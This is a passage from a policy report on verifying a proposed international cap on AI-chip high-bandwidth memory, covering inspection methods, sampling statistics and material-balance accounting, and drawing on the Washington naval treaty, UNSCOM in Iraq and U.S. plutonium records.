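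Memory stacks would not need such long deadlines, because a shredder can destroy one in seconds. If the party in the example spread the destruction of its 2.5 million stacks evenly over four years, it would have to destroy only about 1,700 a day. Proving that the stacks had been destroyed would be harder. The naval treaty provided for no inspectors, but other governments could easily tell whether a battleship still existed. Nobody outside the building would know whether a box of stacks had been shredded or secretly removed.

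Inspectors would need to match each batch with an entry in the baseline, check its capacity, watch the destruction and sign a certificate. Without the capacity check, an owner could hand in 8 GB stacks and claim credit for 16 GB ones. Matching each batch with the baseline stops owners from buying dead stacks that were never listed and destroying them to make room for working ones.

The treaty also let each power turn two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers, which then counted under a separate ceiling. A party might similarly want to put surplus HBM into network equipment or other products outside the cap. It should have to record those stacks in a separate account, because someone could remove them and use them for AI later.

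### Replacement of failed and ageing stacks

Some stacks and accelerators will fail while the agreement is in force. If reporting a failure immediately frees room under the cap, a party can easily exceed the cap by filing false reports. Suppose the party in the example reports failures equal to 3% of its 320 million GB in a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. That is 600,000 stacks of 16 GB. If half the reports are false, the party can buy replacements for 300,000 stacks that still work, enough for 37,500 extra 910Cs a year.

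If failed stacks instead keep counting until an inspector certifies their destruction, the total changes as follows:

new total = old total + acquisitions − exports − certified destruction

One bad memory stack can put a whole 910C accelerator out of use while the other seven stacks still work. If the owner wants credit for all 128 GB, an inspector should see the whole package destroyed. If the agreement lets the owner salvage the seven good stacks, the owner should get credit for only the bad stack's 16 GB.

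The Washington treaty had separate rules for replacing lost ships and ageing ones. If a ship sank or was destroyed by accident, the country that owned it could replace it immediately, within the tonnage ceiling. The replacement took a place in the country's regular building programme, so the country got a new ship earlier without gaining an extra one. For ordinary replacements, construction could not start until the old ship was 17 years old, and the new ship could not enter service until the old one was 20. The country had to tell the other powers which ship it was replacing, when work began and the new ship's dimensions.

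The age limit slowed modernisation, which a ceiling on total tonnage could not do by itself. A memory cap in gigabytes has the same weakness. Three HBM2E stacks of 16 GB provide 48 GB and about 1,230 GB/s. Two HBM3 stacks of 24 GB also provide 48 GB, but at the standard HBM3 speed they provide about 1,640 GB/s. A party that replaced its whole stock this way would gain a third more bandwidth without exceeding its cap. The agreement could set a minimum age, perhaps four years, before an owner may replace memory that still works, or it could add a second limit on total bandwidth.

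The naval treaty let an old ship stay in service until its replacement was complete, because no power wanted a gap in its fleet. Memory owners have less need for this overlap, since a data centre can usually do without a few accelerators for a week. Inspectors could certify the destruction of the old stacks before the owner installs the new ones. Where that is impractical, the agreement could allow a small overlap for a fixed number of days.

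Replacement rights would also help American companies more than Chinese ones. An American cloud company can buy new accelerators to replace those it destroys, while a Chinese company cannot lawfully import loose HBM2E and has only a limited domestic supply of HBM. Under identical rules, the Chinese total could shrink while the American total stayed at its cap. China could fairly ask for licences to import one gigabyte of memory for each gigabyte it is certified to have destroyed. The United States would be more likely to agree if the licences covered only memory no faster than the stacks destroyed.

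## Identifying and sampling declared stacks

All the counting rules depend on inspectors being able to match an entry in the declaration to a real stack and tell whether they have already counted that stack at another site. New START used unique identifiers for this purpose, and HBM stacks may already have an electronic equivalent.

### The identity code inside the stack

HBM has a test connection called the IEEE 1500 port, which manufacturers use to find and repair faults. *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), a standard from the industry body JEDEC, lists the instructions that the port must support. One returns a read-only 82-bit code that identifies the stack.

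| Part of the code | Bits | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 | Separate values for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron |
| Place of manufacture | 4 | Only the manufacturer knows what the values mean |
| Year and week of manufacture | 16 | Gives the earliest date at which anyone could have bought the stack |
| Serial number | 34 | About 17 billion possible values, enough to tell stacks apart |
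| Memory density and stack height | 5 | Separates an 8 GB stack of four dies from a 16 GB stack of eight |
| Working channels | 8 | Shows which of the eight data channels work |
| Part number and technical features | 11 | Helps to confirm the product type |

The density and height bits would let inspectors distinguish 8 GB and 16 GB stacks that look the same. The channel bits could expose some dead stacks, but they probably record a stack's condition when it left the factory, so they would miss any later damage at a packaging plant. The standard also requires a built-in self-test, which inspectors could run to see whether the memory still works. The test erases the memory's contents, so on a running accelerator the owner would have to save its work first.

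The stockpiled stacks probably contain this code, but this has not been confirmed. The 2015 standard predates HBM2E, which Synopsys' *What is High Bandwidth Memory 3* assigns to a later revision, JESD235D. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, writes that HBM has included the IEEE 1500 port from the first generation to HBM3, so the stacks almost certainly have the port. Samsung may not have filled in every field on its HBM2E, but a test on a few stacks of known origin would show whether it did.

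Reading the code from a loose stack should take very little time. According to JEDEC's figures, the port is ready less than a millisecond after the power stabilises, and inspectors could then read the 82 bits in under two microseconds. Making contact would be harder, because the stack's connection points are 25 micrometres wide and as little as 55 micrometres apart. Inspectors would need precise probing equipment of the kind that memory makers use, and they would have to avoid damaging stacks that the owner still wanted to use.

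Once a packaging firm has mounted the stack, reading the code is possible in principle. The JEDEC standard allows it at any time, even while the memory is in use, without losing stored data. However, the processor beside the stack has to send the command. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM omits the access port and control logic of the usual chip-testing standard. The JEDEC standard also lets a designer build a package that never uses the test port. It is unconfirmed whether an Ascend 910C can pass the code to an inspector.

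Huawei has software that examines mounted memory. Huawei's *On-Chip Memory Diagnosis* describes stress tests for the HBM in Atlas A2 and A3 products, and its *Real-Time Device Status* lists memory type and error counts among the information displayed. It is unclear whether any Huawei tool can also show a stack's maker and serial number. The labels may not reliably identify HBM either. The diagnosis tool groups the Ascend 950PR with the HBM products, but Epoch AI thinks that chip's memory is closer to LPDDR.

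Even if the software could show serial numbers, inspectors would have to trust a program written by the company they were inspecting. The JEDEC standard describes no digital signature for the identity code, so a modified program could display whatever number the declaration contained. Scher and Thiergart point out a similar weakness in chips that report their own location, where anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the report, but faking an HBM identity code would not require a key.

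Inspectors might be able to bypass the processor by using a second test port, the "direct access" port that JEDEC provides for the memory maker, which is wired to the outside of the package. Samsung might be able to read the code this way without Huawei's software. However, each maker decides what its port can do, so inspectors would need Samsung's help. The processor can also lock the port until the power is turned off. This route is worth testing before negotiators rely on it, because the alternatives for mounted stacks are less reliable or destructive.

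### Manufacturing dates and purchase dates

Like a teardown, the code cannot show when the present owner bought a stack, because the maker writes the date and nobody updates it when the stack is sold. A date in March 2025 would disprove an owner's claim to have bought the stack before December 2024, but a date in October 2024 would not confirm it. To establish the purchase date, inspectors would need a sales record that includes the serial number or at least the batch.

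### Other ways to examine a stack

The cheapest method is to read the marks on the outside of a stack. Micron prints a date code with the year and week on most of its memory components, and some also have a unique number inscribed by laser. These are general rules for Micron's parts, so its HBM stacks may not have such marks, and the rules are even weaker evidence about Samsung's stacks. A heat sink or lid may also hide the top of a mounted stack. A forger with a laser engraver could copy a mark much more easily than a code inside the silicon.

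Counting stacks from the outside can give the wrong number even when nobody is cheating. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the package of the original Ascend 910 contained four HBM2E stacks and two dummy dies. An inspector who took every block beside the processor for memory would count six stacks, 50% too many. A dishonest owner could exploit this by mounting blank silicon where the declaration listed memory.

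X-ray imaging should expose a blank die, because it lacks the thousands of vertical metal connections in a real stack. Inspectors could also count the layers in a good enough side image, and so tell a four-die stack from an eight-die one. An X-ray can't show the serial number or the date, and it probably can't show whether the memory works. Imaging would also reveal the package's internal layout, which the chip designer may regard as secret.

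Destructive teardown gives the strongest evidence of what a package contains. A laboratory opens the package, photographs the dies and compares them with known products. Teardown revealed Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C, for example. The cost depends mostly on the value of the hardware destroyed. If a loose HBM2E stack is worth about $140, as the estimated value of Samsung's last shipments implies, 299 stacks would cost about $42,000 before laboratory fees. At the September 2026 price of 110,000 yuan each, 299 boards with a 910C would cost about 33 million yuan.

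The costs in this table are a rough ranking and not quoted prices.

| Method | What it reveals | Cost | Intrusiveness | Resistance to forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity code, loose stack | Maker, date, serial number, capacity | Moderate; needs probing equipment | Moderate; handling could damage the stack | High if inspectors trust the reader |
| Identity code, mounted stack | The same, if the processor passes it on | Low | Low to moderate; needs access to the machine | Low if the owner's software reports it |
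| Package marking | Possibly date and part number | Very low | Low, unless a heat sink covers the mark | Low |
| X-ray | Presence and number of stacks, possibly layers | Moderate | Moderate; shows the package layout | High against blank dies, low against dead memory |
| Teardown | Maker, die design, number of layers | High for accelerators | Very high; destroys the item | Very high |

For loose stacks, the identity code is the best main test, and inspectors would tear down a stack if its result looked suspicious. For accelerators, inspectors could read the codes of a large sample through the owner's software, then tear down a few of those units at random. The owner would not know in advance which reports the laboratory would check.

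### How many stacks to check

Inspectors could not test millions of stacks, but they could test a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the declared stacks is false. A stack is false if it is missing, has the wrong capacity or differs from its entry in some other way that matters. One random check then misses the false stacks with probability 1 − f. All of n independent checks miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one is:

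P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the stacks are false, 298 checks give a probability just under 95%, and 299 checks give just over 95%. To find the number of checks for any other case, inspectors can rearrange the formula and round up:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

The next table applies this to 2.8 million loose stacks, Epoch AI's lower estimate of what Huawei had left at the start of 2026.

| Share that is false | Number of false stacks | 910Cs that number would equip | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
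|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280,000 | 35,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 28,000 | 3,500 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,800 | 350 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the stock. For a 95% chance of finding a false stack when 1% are false, inspectors would need about 290 checks on a single batch of 4,800 stacks, and only slightly more on the whole stock of 2.8 million. Sampling therefore takes little work even for a large stock, provided that inspectors only want assurance about the total. The same assurance about each of 20 warehouses would take nearly 6,000 checks.

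The difference matters if one site is much worse than the rest. Suppose a warehouse declares 10,000 stacks but has none, while every other site is honest. The missing stacks would make up only 0.36% of the declared national stock, and 299 random checks across the country would miss the empty warehouse about a third of the time. One visit would reveal it. Inspectors should therefore visit every large site and sample randomly within each one.

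If 299 checks find nothing wrong, inspectors have shown that they would probably have noticed if 1% or more of the declaration were false. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the declaration is true. An owner who falsified 0.1% of the entries would escape such a sample about three times in four.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose at random from all the declared stacks. The owner must submit its list before they choose and must not be able to guess or influence the choice. Storing stacks in boxes makes random selection harder. With 100 stacks in a box, the 2.8 million declared stacks would fill 28,000 boxes, and an owner could put all 28,000 false stacks into 280 of them. If inspectors tried to save time by opening three random boxes and testing all 300 stacks inside, they would have only a 3% chance of finding the fraud, because they would have made only three random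 choices. Taking one stack from each of 299 randomly chosen boxes would restore the 95% chance, but inspectors would have to open many more boxes.

It also assumes that the test always recognises a false stack. If it does so only with probability d, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Inspectors can estimate d by secretly mixing stacks they know to be false into a trial. If the test catches all 20 such stacks, they can be 95% confident that d is at least 86%. At 86%, they would need 347 checks instead of 299. If the owner can beat the test every time, for instance by altering the software that reports serial numbers, then d is zero, and so is P, no matter how many checks inspectors make.

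The test can also reject good stacks. If it wrongly rejects one in 200, an honest owner would face at least one false alarm in 78% of inspections with 299 checks. The agreement should therefore provide for a second test by a different method before anyone alleges a violation.

### Seals, tags and cameras for stored stacks

Inspectors could seal the boxes they have checked, as chemical weapons inspectors do with containers of agent. They would need numbered seals that nobody can open and replace without leaving a trace, and they would photograph each seal to compare at the next visit. An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the box since inspectors sealed it, so they have to sample the contents first, or a box of dead stacks could go unnoticed for years.

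Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for verifying AI agreements should provide this kind of evidence of tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than try to make tampering impossible. That standard suits boxes of memory, because a government could certainly break into its own warehouse, and the inspectors' task is to make sure they would find out. Ansari also concludes that the technical mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as meters built into AI chips, are the least mature. Loose stacks do no computing, so they could not use such meters and would have to depend on simpler equipment.

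Tags would work for boxes and trays but would hardly work for the stacks themselves. A label on top of a stack could interfere with packaging and cooling, and the stack's identity code already does the same job. A tag on a box has to break when removed, or the owner could move it to a box of scrap and take away the box of working stacks.

At a plant that builds 300,000 910Cs a year, workers would break the seals on about 66 boxes of 100 stacks every day, and inspectors could not attend each time. Cameras, which Scher and Thiergart propose for data centres, would be more practical. They should cover the doors and the place where workers open boxes, because individual stacks are too small to follow on video (100 of them side by side cover about the same area as a phone). The plant should also record how many stacks go into production each day, and inspectors could then compare these records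 with the number of finished accelerators and rejected parts.

### Protecting trade secrets during inspections

The identity code could undermine the earlier recommendation to let owners leave a stack's origin blank, because an inspector who connected a reader would see the maker and serial number.

One answer is a reader that never displays the stack's identity code. Baker and colleagues suggest that devices vetted by both sides could check AI data centres without disclosing confidential information. A memory reader could follow the same principle, and its task would be much simpler. It would combine the identity code with a secret key to produce a fingerprint, then show only the stack's capacity and whether the fingerprint was on the owner's list. The key would stop anyone from testing guessed serial numbers against the list.

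The readers at all sites would have to use the same key, so that a stack always produced the same fingerprint. Duplicates would then show up if an owner moved a batch between warehouses to have it counted twice. The simpler method described earlier would hide them, because it uses a random number for each line of the declaration.

Inspectors would worry that the owner had altered the reader, and the owner would worry that it copied more than it should. The two sides could build a batch of readers together, each choose some to take apart, and use the rest. For a mounted stack, the owner could shut down the accelerator and clear its memory before the reading, so that no customer's data or AI model was present. Inspectors could also agree to cover nearby machines, keep X-ray images on site, and take only the stack count out of the building.

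### Stacks that are not on the list

Sampling tests whether the entries in a declaration are correct, but it does not detect stacks that the owner left out. The party described earlier that declared only 2 million of its 3 million stacks would pass every check, because none of its entries would be false and f would be zero. Baker and colleagues likewise treat checking declared AI activity and ruling out undeclared activity as separate tasks.

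Inspectors can narrow the gap slightly by choosing stacks from the shelves and looking for their entries on the list, as well as choosing entries and looking for the stacks. If a storeroom holds 60 boxes and the list shows 48, this will reveal the extra 12. It works only in rooms that the inspectors enter, and an owner who wanted to hide a million stacks would presumably keep them somewhere else.

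## Reconciling declarations with suppliers' records

Inspectors can learn about stacks outside the rooms they enter by calculating how many the owner should have. If a company bought 5 million stacks and can show what happened to 3 million of them, it should still hold 2 million. If it declares 1 million and inspectors find 1 million, every entry is correct, but another million stacks are unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain tracking and mandatory reporting among the ways to locate existing AI chips. A material balance compares the results of these two methods.

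### The balance and the records behind it

For loose stacks, the balance is:

expected stock = opening stock + purchases − mounted − lost in packaging − failed − destroyed − transferred

inventory difference = expected stock − counted stock

A positive difference means stacks are missing. A negative one means the owner has more stacks than its records imply, perhaps because it bought some on the grey market. Mounted stacks still count toward the cap, but they move to a second account for accelerators. In that account, the number of accelerators built should equal the total in service, in storage, exported and scrapped.

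| Term | Main record | Who controls it | Possible cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Sales ledgers and export declarations | Samsung, SK Hynix, distributors, Korean customs | Buyers' invoices, Chinese import records |
| Mounted | Production logs, accelerator serial numbers | Packaging firms, chip designers | Data-centre operators' asset lists |
| Lost in packaging | Test and scrap records | Packaging firms | Ruined packages, loss rates at similar plants |
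| Failed before mounting | Test results on delivery | Owners, packaging firms | Refunds in the supplier's ledger |
| Destroyed | Recyclers' receipts | Owners, recycling firms | Inspectors' certificates |
| Transferred | Resale invoices, shipping papers | Distributors, brokers | The recipient's records |

Most of these records belong to the owner or to companies that work for it, and a packaging plant that depends on Huawei's orders might not want to contradict Huawei's figures. Purchase records are the exception, because foreign sellers have copies that the owner cannot alter.

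All the records must cover the same period. If the purchase total includes stacks delivered in 2022 but the production figures begin in 2024, the memory in accelerators built in 2022 or 2023 will appear to be missing.

### A trial balance from published estimates

The only published figures detailed enough for a trial calculation come from Patel and colleagues, who put purchases at 13 million stacks and Ascend shipments at 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2024 units were 910Bs, and the calculation treats them all as 910Bs. It does the same for the 152,000 units in 2025 that were not 910Cs.

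| Output | Units | Stacks per unit | Stacks mounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all treated as 910B | 507,000 | 4 | 2.03 million |
| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 8 | 5.22 million |
| 2025, others treated as 910B | 152,000 | 4 | 0.61 million |
| Total | 1,312,000 | | 7.86 million |

That leaves about 5.1 million of the 13 million stacks unaccounted for. They could be in other companies' chips, in storage or scrapped at packaging plants, and some may never have existed if the purchase estimate is too high. The remainder would fall by 400,000 stacks for every 100,000 of the 2024 units that were actually 910Cs.

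Packaging losses considerably affect how many stacks remain. If a fraction y of the stacks that enter packaging end up in working accelerators, the plant uses 7.86 million ÷ y stacks. The next table shows the number remaining, in millions, for different yields and purchase totals. The 11.4 million row counts only Samsung's direct deliveries, and the 10 and 15 million rows are illustrative.

| Stacks bought | No losses | 90% yield | 80% yield | 70% yield |
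|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| 11.4 million | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 13 million | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 15 million | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The negative figure means that at least one input is wrong, or that Huawei used memory from outside the purchase total. The lower production estimate widens the range further. If Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, as Bloomberg's reporting implies, 8 million of the 13 million stacks would remain, assuming no losses.

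Using a single yield for both products is a simplification. Suppose that 2% of attempts to attach a stack fail, and that one failure ruins the whole package. About 8% of packages with four stacks, such as the 910B, would then fail, compared with about 15% of packages with eight, such as the 910C. Inspectors would need the loss record for each product, because a plant that moved from the 910B to the 910C could honestly report a sudden rise in scrap.

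SemiAnalysis forecast that the stock would reach zero by the end of 2025. For this to happen through packaging losses alone, plants would have had to ruin about 40% of the stacks they used. The estimate leaves 11 million stacks after the 2024 output. The dies expected from SMIC in 2025, for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, would have needed just under 10 million, even if all of them had received memory. The forecast therefore requires large losses or large purchases by other companies. Patel and colleagues say they assume lower packaging yields than those of the leading foreign firms.

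Epoch AI assumes a fifth for both other buyers' share and packaging losses, and these assumptions could explain most of the gap. Under them, Huawei would have started with 10.4 million stacks and used 9.8 million, leaving about 600,000. But Epoch AI's own model, which uses some different inputs, leaves Huawei with 2.8 million. Published estimates are therefore consistent with Huawei having very few loose stacks or several million, and they could not show whether a declaration was a million short. Only the companies' records could narrow the range.

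### The growth media in Iraq

UN inspectors used a material balance in Iraq, where the government was uncooperative. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the declarations. Iraq maintained that its biological work had consisted of basic research by ten people.

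In autumn 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed its information from inspections, talks with Iraq and supporting governments, and tried to account for Iraq's biological equipment and growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. In April, UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi procurement agency had imported nearly 39,000 kg of media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the media would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

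The packaging did not fit the explanation either. Hospitals normally buy media in packs of up to 1 kg, because it spoils soon after opening, but these drums held 25 to 100 kg. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the media and the paperwork. It produced documents to support part of this account, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

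Suppliers provided some of the evidence, though UNSCOM did not attribute the 39-tonne figure to their records, and Iraq acknowledged the import. One potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. Another described an order for air filters for the laboratories at Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed. In June, UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) added that governments had supplied more documents on Iraq's biological purchases. For the chemical programme, UNSCOM had also asked several governments to verify what companies on their territory had sold.

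Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced two agents at Al Hakam. According to an American intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US Senate report, the evidence on growth media forced the admission. Iraq's deputy prime minister had also linked any disclosure to the prospect of sanctions ending, so the evidence was probably not the only cause.

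The gap in the balance showed that the declaration was false, but it did not reveal the weapons. Iraq still denied having filled any weapons with the agents. On 17 August, after the general who had run much of the programme fled to Jordan, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes a strong suspicion that Iraq, between the two admissions, had adjusted its new figures for agent production and growth-media consumption to account for the missing media. By then Iraq knew which total it had to match. A chip company that knew the suppliers' total could similarly raise its reported packaging losses until no memory appeared to be missing. Inspectors should therefore obtain the suppliers' figures first and keep them secret until the owners have declared their stocks, output and losses.

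Iraq had manipulated other figures in its balances too. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, to conceal its own production of missile engines. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) reports that an Iraqi document showed about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs used in the 1980s than Iraq had declared. Iraq also said that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed by then. When inspectors tested a dozen similar shells from a former storage site in 1998, the agent was still 94% to 97% pure. Memory stacks that a company has written off as lost or dead may likewise still work.

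Records that UNSCOM obtained in 1995 showed that Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment had also made at least $100 million in undeclared purchases. Sellers' records don't cover what a country makes for itself. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for weapons after the invasion of 2003, found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth media. For HBM, inspectors would need separate production records from CXMT and other Chinese makers.

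### Gaps in honest accounts

The U.S. government's published account of its own plutonium also fails to balance. According to the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the government had acquired 111.7 tonnes by 2009 and removed 14.0 tonnes through weapons tests, waste and other means. After a small adjustment for rounding and secret transactions, 97.8 tonnes should have remained, but the inventory was 95.4 tonnes. The difference of 2.4 tonnes is about 2% of acquisitions. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, so the gap is equivalent to about 300 bombs.

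The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, part of a 1996 account, attributes the difference between recorded and measured plutonium mainly to uncertain measurements, material stuck in plant equipment, spills and recording errors. About 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were less accurate. The busiest sites had the largest differences, which the department took as a sign that ordinary operations were responsible.

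The U.S. Department of Energy used more than arithmetic to rule out theft of nuclear material. When an inventory difference fell outside statistical limits, the department investigated it, looked for security breaches at the same time, and could halt the operation until it had an explanation. The department's *Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences*, which covers six months of 1977, concluded from these explanations and the absence of physical signs of theft that nobody had taken a significant amount. The conclusion is weaker because the department was judging its own facilities and a skilled thief might leave no signs.

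Later evidence supported the innocent explanation. The plutonium difference was 2.8 tonnes in 1994, but workers recovered 0.4 tonnes when they cleaned out the Rocky Flats and Hanford sites. The Department of Energy attributed another 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s, because old records had understated the waste's plutonium content. A packaging plant's scrap bins could similarly contain more stacks than its logs show, so inspectors should ask owners to keep ruined packages until the baseline is settled.

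In South Africa, outside inspectors checked the government's nuclear declaration. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, and in 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six bombs. IAEA inspectors used old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium its pilot plant could have made. They initially found an apparent discrepancy in the plant's uranium balance, but after further work on the records and the waste, the agency judged the declared amount consistent with what the plant could have produced. The inspectors needed the government's cooperation to get access to both the records and the people who had run the plant.

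For memory stacks, most of the honest uncertainty would come from packaging. If the errors in the records are independent, they combine as follows:

total uncertainty = √(a² + b² + c²)

Here a, b and c are the uncertainties from purchases, mounted stacks and packaging losses. Suppose good records establish purchases of 13 million stacks to within 0.5%, so a is 65,000. They also establish the number mounted to within 0.5%, so b is about 49,000 after allowing for losses. The packaging yield is 80%, give or take two percentage points, so c is about 250,000. The total uncertainty is then about 260,000 stacks, or 2% of purchases. That is the same proportion as the American plutonium difference, and enough stacks for about 32,000 910Cs.

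A perfect purchase ledger would barely reduce this figure, but knowing the yield to within half a percentage point would reduce it to about 100,000. Sales ledgers are valuable because they are independent of the owner, but once inspectors have these ledgers, they should spend most of their effort checking the packaging plants' scrap. The formula covers only honest errors, and a company that invents losses can make the difference as small as it likes.

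Iraq could not account for 44% of the growth media it imported in 1988. The 5.1 million stacks left over in the trial balance are a similar share of estimated purchases, 39%, but that is little evidence about Chinese companies' honesty, because the figure comes from outsiders' estimates and nobody has yet asked the companies to explain it. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, separated two kinds of open question about Iraq in a document on the Federation of American Scientists site. Some were open because Iraq lacked convincing evidence, as a company would if its scrap log were missing. A few were open because evidence contradicted Iraq's account, as a plant's closure would contradict a log reporting 100,000 stacks ruined there that month.

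The Iraqi case also shows how easily people can read too much into an unexplained gap. The American intelligence estimate quoted in the Senate report cited the unresolved accounts as part of its case that Iraq still had biological weapons. It added that Iraq's past output of anthrax and botulinum toxin might have been two to four times what Iraq claimed. The Iraq Survey Group later found no direct evidence that Iraq had used its homemade media to produce anthrax after 1991. A gap in a memory owner's accounts would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove there was a hidden warehouse.

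The agreement would still need a rule for gaps that nobody can explain. In August 1998, Iraq argued that UNSCOM had to declare it compliant unless the commission could prove that Iraq still had banned items. UNSCOM rejected this because Iraq controlled access to the most important information. A memory agreement could count any difference beyond the normal uncertainty against the party's cap until the party explained it. If the difference were a million stacks of 16 GB and the uncertainty were 260,000, then 740,000 stacks would count, or about 11.8 million GB. This would give owners a strong reason to keep records, but it could also punish a party for a supplier's mistake. Once owners have submitted their own figures, they should be able to see and dispute the suppliers' figures.

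### Access to the sellers' ledgers

Samsung and SK Hynix would probably not share their sales records voluntarily. The records contain prices and customers' names, and they might show that a Chinese buyer had ordered far more memory than it needed for its own products. Since both companies deny supplying Huawei after 2020, an investigator could use such an order to ask what they knew. Chinese customers might also switch suppliers if their purchases were disclosed. But a supplier that had sold lawfully might welcome a limited check that supported its account.

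No existing law obviously lets foreign inspectors demand the ledgers. The American rule of December 2024 covers Samsung's memory only from the date the rule took effect, so it gives the United States little power over earlier sales to buyers other than Huawei. South Korea could pass a law requiring its companies to cooperate, especially if it joined the agreement itself. If it did not join, the United States and China could sponsor a binding Security Council resolution, since both are permanent members.

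The UN Security Council required member states to give UNSCOM information, but in 1999, eight years after it began work, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to reply about Iraq's foreign purchases. The parties to a memory agreement should obtain South Korea's consent before the data date and ask it to immediately order Korean suppliers to preserve their records. Korean commercial law generally requires companies to keep their main books for ten years but vouchers for only five, so companies could lawfully discard some 2024 invoices from 2029.

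Customs data would be a useful but rough second source. The international tariff code for memory chips does not separate HBM from other kinds, so officials would have to rely on product descriptions or part numbers. Export declarations also record a shipment's destination but not its final user.

Confidentiality made it easier for governments to help the inspectors in Iraq. A British minister told Parliament that the government did not usually comment in detail on UNSCOM's information about companies that had traded with Iraq (Hansard, 1995). UNMOVIC later left the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals out of its published history of Iraqi procurement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, a UN spokesman asked whether a company should be held responsible for selling a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) that it thought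 was for making beer. Memory distributors could also say they were mistaken about what a buyer wanted the memory for.

Inspectors could get most of what they need from suppliers' sales totals, without customers' names. For a supplier such as Samsung, an independent auditor would check the totals against a random sample of invoices. The auditor could also check that the number of stacks Samsung made equals the number it sold, scrapped or still holds. If Samsung left sales of a million stacks to China out of its report, it would have to account for those stacks some other way.

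### Resale through intermediaries

Resale complicates a national balance less than a company's. Suppose Samsung sells 500,000 stacks to a distributor in Shenzhen, which passes 300,000 to a chip designer and 200,000 to a trading company. Each domestic sale moves stacks from one company's account to another's, so China's expected total remains 500,000. If the trading company then closes and its records disappear, inspectors still know that 200,000 stacks are unaccounted for, but not which company has them.

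The ledgers are therefore poor evidence against any one owner. Samsung's ledgers may not mention Huawei, since Patel and colleagues say that other Chinese customers passed the memory on to it. The Chinese government can more easily trace these sales because its tax authority collects invoices for domestic trade, but it may not want to expose companies that helped Huawei get around American restrictions.

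Shipments routed through other countries are harder to handle, because they can leave stacks out of the Chinese total. In the CoAsia and Faraday trade, Samsung's ledger would have shown a sale to a distributor outside mainland China, and customs officers could have mistaken the packages for ordinary processors. To find these shipments, inspectors would need the distributors' and packaging firms' books as well as Samsung's.

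For later sales, sellers and buyers could both report each transfer when it happens. UNMOVIC (2006) judged that import and export monitoring had given a high degree of confidence that Iraq did not divert goods with both civilian and military uses. Monitoring would probably work less well for HBM, because Iraq was under UN sanctions and smugglers moving small boxes of memory would not report them. Monitoring also could not recover the records of a trading company that closed before the agreement began.

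## Detecting undeclared stacks after the baseline

A material balance may suggest that a million stacks are missing, but it cannot show where they are. To find them after the baseline, inspectors would need evidence that somebody was storing, packaging, installing or running undeclared memory. That evidence is scarce while the stacks are in storage and plentiful only once they are in running machines.

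### Evidence at each stage

Loose stacks draw no power, need no cooling and take up very little space. An HBM2E stack is about 0.7 millimetres thick. At 110 square millimetres each and without trays, the 13 million stacks in SemiAnalysis's estimate would occupy:

13 million × 110 mm² × 0.7 mm ≈ 1 cubic metre

The stock would weigh a little over two tonnes as silicon. Trays and boxes would multiply its volume, but even at 50 cubic metres it would fit in one large shipping container. Evidence of storage therefore consists mostly of paperwork and what employees know.

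Packaging leaves more evidence, because every set of stacks needs a processor and an interposer, and the work takes precise equipment and trained staff. A million stacks would need processor dies for 125,000 Ascend 910Cs, and the foundry that made those dies should have a record of them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks all new AI chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. For loose memory, this works only if the tracking covers every processor that could use it, because somebody could mount a hidden stack years later beside a processor that had also escaped the baseline.

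Installation involves still more people, including server makers, delivery firms and data-centre engineers, and it normally produces a list of serial numbers. Once running, the machines need a large, steady supply of electricity and a way to remove heat. Operation is the only stage that outsiders have much chance of detecting from a distance.

### How small a running facility can be

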